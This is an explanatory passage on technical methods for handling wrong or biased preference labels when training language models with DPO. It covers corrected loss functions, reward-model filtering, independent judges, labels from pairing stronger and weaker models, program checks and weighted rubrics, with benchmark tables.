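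When the reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 20% to 30% doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, the reward model is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree on 22% of pairs, and the original label will be right in 61% of those disagreements. If the labels are instead right 80% of the time and the reward model 95%, they will disagree on 23% of pairs, but the original label will be right in only 17% of the disagreements. Reversing the disputed labels would make the dataset less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second, although the disagreement rates are almost the same.

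Many of the pairs on which the original labeller and the reward model disagree may be near ties. In HelpSteer, most of the differences between the two scores were close to zero, so there may be no clearly wrong order. A label can still be wrong when the labeller and the model agree, because they may share a bias.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five old ones. They kept pairs in which the prompt was well written and the chosen response had the higher FsfairX score, and dropped chosen responses with low scores. The table compares policies trained on successive versions of UltraMix with policies trained on the dataset for Tülu 3, an open language model. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

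| Training data | Pairs | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before preference training) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more questions and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first version was only slightly better than the Tülu 3 dataset on average, and worse for coding and following precise instructions. The filters had removed too many of the pairs that teach these skills, and the larger gains came after the researchers restored some of them. They also found that no single filter was enough, so the experiment supports careful data selection in general but doesn't show how much the reward model's check contributed. The labels of at least 187,000 of the final pairs match FsfairX's rankings, so the dataset probably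 contains some of FsfairX's biases.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

If developers know how many labels are wrong but not which ones, they can change the DPO loss. Let $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair, where $z$ is the policy's margin, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that flip at random. Two common alternatives are

$$
\text{conservative: } (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}
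$$

The conservative loss allows for a small chance that each label is wrong. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it as an upper bound on the loss for noisy labels and points out that it is biased. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced the corrected loss, which on average equals the loss on clean labels.

With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is $1.33\,\ell(z) - 0.33\,\ell(-z)$. If the first response is truly better, 80% of labels say so and contribute this loss. The other 20% have the responses the wrong way round and contribute $1.33\,\ell(-z) - 0.33\,\ell(z)$. The average is

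$$
0.8\,\big[1.33\,\ell(z) - 0.33\,\ell(-z)\big] + 0.2\,\big[1.33\,\ell(-z) - 0.33\,\ell(z)\big] = \ell(z)
$$

because the two $\ell(-z)$ terms cancel. At a flip rate of zero, the corrected loss is ordinary DPO. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information to recover.

The table shows the margins that minimise each loss when people prefer the better response 90% of the time, so the correct margin is always 2.20. The length-bias columns use the earlier example, in which labels flip 40% of the time when the better response is shorter and never otherwise, so the average flip rate is still 20%.

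| Loss | Random flips | Length bias, better response longer | Length bias, better response shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.05 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| Conservative | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| Corrected | 2.20 | no limit | 0.55 |

The corrected loss fully corrects for random label flips, while the conservative loss makes the policy's preferences even weaker than ordinary DPO does. But the corrected loss makes length bias worse, because it raises the margin without limit where the labels are already right and corrects too little where they are often wrong.

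Even with random flips, the correction works only on average over many similar pairs. With a 20% flip rate, each label's gradient is initially 1.67 times as large as under ordinary DPO, whether the label is right or wrong. A policy that memorises individual labels will therefore memorise the wrong ones too. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that the correction gives better results than ordinary DPO with noisy labels on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

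*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to correct each pair separately during training. If the policy's margin strongly contradicts a label, the method partly reverses the label, and if the margin is close to average, it treats the pair more like a tie. In a test with 20% of the labels swapped at random, by the end of training the method ranked a swapped pair as more suspect than an unswapped one about 73% of the time. A policy trained by this method with 30% of the labels swapped beat one trained by ordinary DPO on unswapped data in 62% of comparisons, although on only 80 prompts. In the main experiments, which added no noise, the conservative loss did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons.

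This method doesn't need a known flip rate, but it relies on the policy to detect mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that it can fail when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. For example, if the policy has already learned to favour longer answers, it won't detect a label that wrongly favours a long answer.

### An independent judge and fresh human labels

The labeller shouldn't also judge the trained policy, because a judge that shares the labeller's preferences can overrate it. The choice of judge can matter even when the judge didn't label the data. Cho and colleagues' policy beat ordinary DPO in 76.9% of comparisons on the 80 prompts with a Skywork reward model as judge, but in 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. With the same change of judge, the win rate of ROPO, a competing method, fell from 71.9% to 55.0%.

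Even a judge model from another company may have learned from similar preference data, so it may share the reward model's errors. Tests with fixed answers don't cover qualities such as clarity or tone, so developers need people to judge those.

When two models disagree, new human labels can show which is right, and only a small part of the dataset needs them. With 400 random pairs, a developer can estimate an error rate of 25% to within about four percentage points. If the chosen response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the same sample can reveal length bias. It would easily show a difference as large as FsfairX's on RewardBench, where the error rates for the two kinds of pair are about 5% and 22%. Three votes on each pair would cost between $2,400 and $6,000.

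The annotators should see responses from the current policy, in random order and without the existing label. Even then, human labels can't reveal a bias that the annotators share with the reward model. For example, if both rate confident answers too highly, someone has to check whether the answers are factually correct.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Developers can avoid scoring errors by using labels that don't come from a reward model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* always marked the response from the larger of two small Qwen models as chosen. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, 80.5% of its labels matched. The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with DPO.

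| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Mathematics (MATH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.2 |
| Larger model's response always chosen | 63.4 | 57.7 | 42.6 |
| Same responses, labels from GPT-4o | 62.9 | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference dataset | 63.0 | 56.1 | 42.6 |

The simple rule worked as well as GPT-4o on average, though GPT-4o's labels were clearly better for truthfulness. The original dataset used responses from much stronger models, and its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000.

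A smaller experiment helps explain why weak responses can improve a stronger model. The researchers used DPO to train a Llama model that normally wrote about 6 sections with bold headings per answer. In each training pair, the chosen response had 3 such sections and the rejected one had 2. After training, the model wrote 81 per answer. It had learned the direction of the difference, towards more sections, and went far beyond the number in any training response. This effect is useful only when the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in quality.

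The method suits developers who have two models of clearly different ability and want broad improvement at low cost. In tests with pairs from seven Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse. The researchers suspect this happened because the rejected responses were so much better than the policy's own that it learned to avoid good behaviour. The method also can't label two responses from the same policy, and the policy may pick up any habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks.

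Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. The results were similar to those from stronger data, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions and a check confirmed that only the chosen one was correct.

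They also used solutions from a single model to test how much correctness matters. The policy scored about 71.1 on mathematics before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards, across all the combinations of correct and incorrect solutions they used. Pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one worked best, but pairs with an incorrect chosen solution and a correct rejected one also raised the score. The differences are small, and the policy was already strong at mathematics. Still, if training on reversed labels can raise a score, a higher score after DPO is weak evidence that the labels were right.

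### Answers checked by a program

When a prompt has a known answer, a program can check the final answer in each response against it. A program can also run tests on code and check instructions such as a word limit by counting. The response's length and tone do not affect the result unless the program is checking them.

Such labels need at least one response that passes and one that fails, so Lee and colleagues kept only problems for which DeepSeek-R1 had written both correct and incorrect solutions. The program can't identify the clearest explanation when every response passes, or the most nearly correct response when they all fail. A reward model could still rank the responses in these cases.

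Programs that check answers also make errors. They can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accept a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They can also accept code that fails on an untested case. These errors can be systematic. For example, a test suite without an empty list will accept every program that fails only on empty lists.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses. It suits open-ended tasks, such as advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer but developers can describe what they want. The judge that Jia and colleagues built, which writes new criteria for each pair, gives each criterion a weight $w$ and a verdict $v$ from −2 to 2, and a program combines them:

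$$
s = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}
$$

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1. If the first response is slightly more accurate (+1) but much less clear (−2), the weighted average is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, so the first response wins. A person who disagrees with this result can see whether they disagree with the verdict on one of the criteria or with a weight.

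The rubric's quality matters a good deal. The judge scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2 with guidelines that the researchers had refined using about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, compared with 85.4 with the original guidelines. When it wrote its criteria from the prompt, without seeing the responses, it scored 86.2.

Rubrics don't stop a judge from misreading responses. A judge that mistakes confidence for accuracy will do so under any rubric, and a criterion that nobody wrote down may have no effect on the label. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, Jia and colleagues' system was right on 92.9% of the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2 but only 26.9% of the questions with precise instructions. The system can leave checking such instructions to a program, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each instruction that a response follows or breaks.
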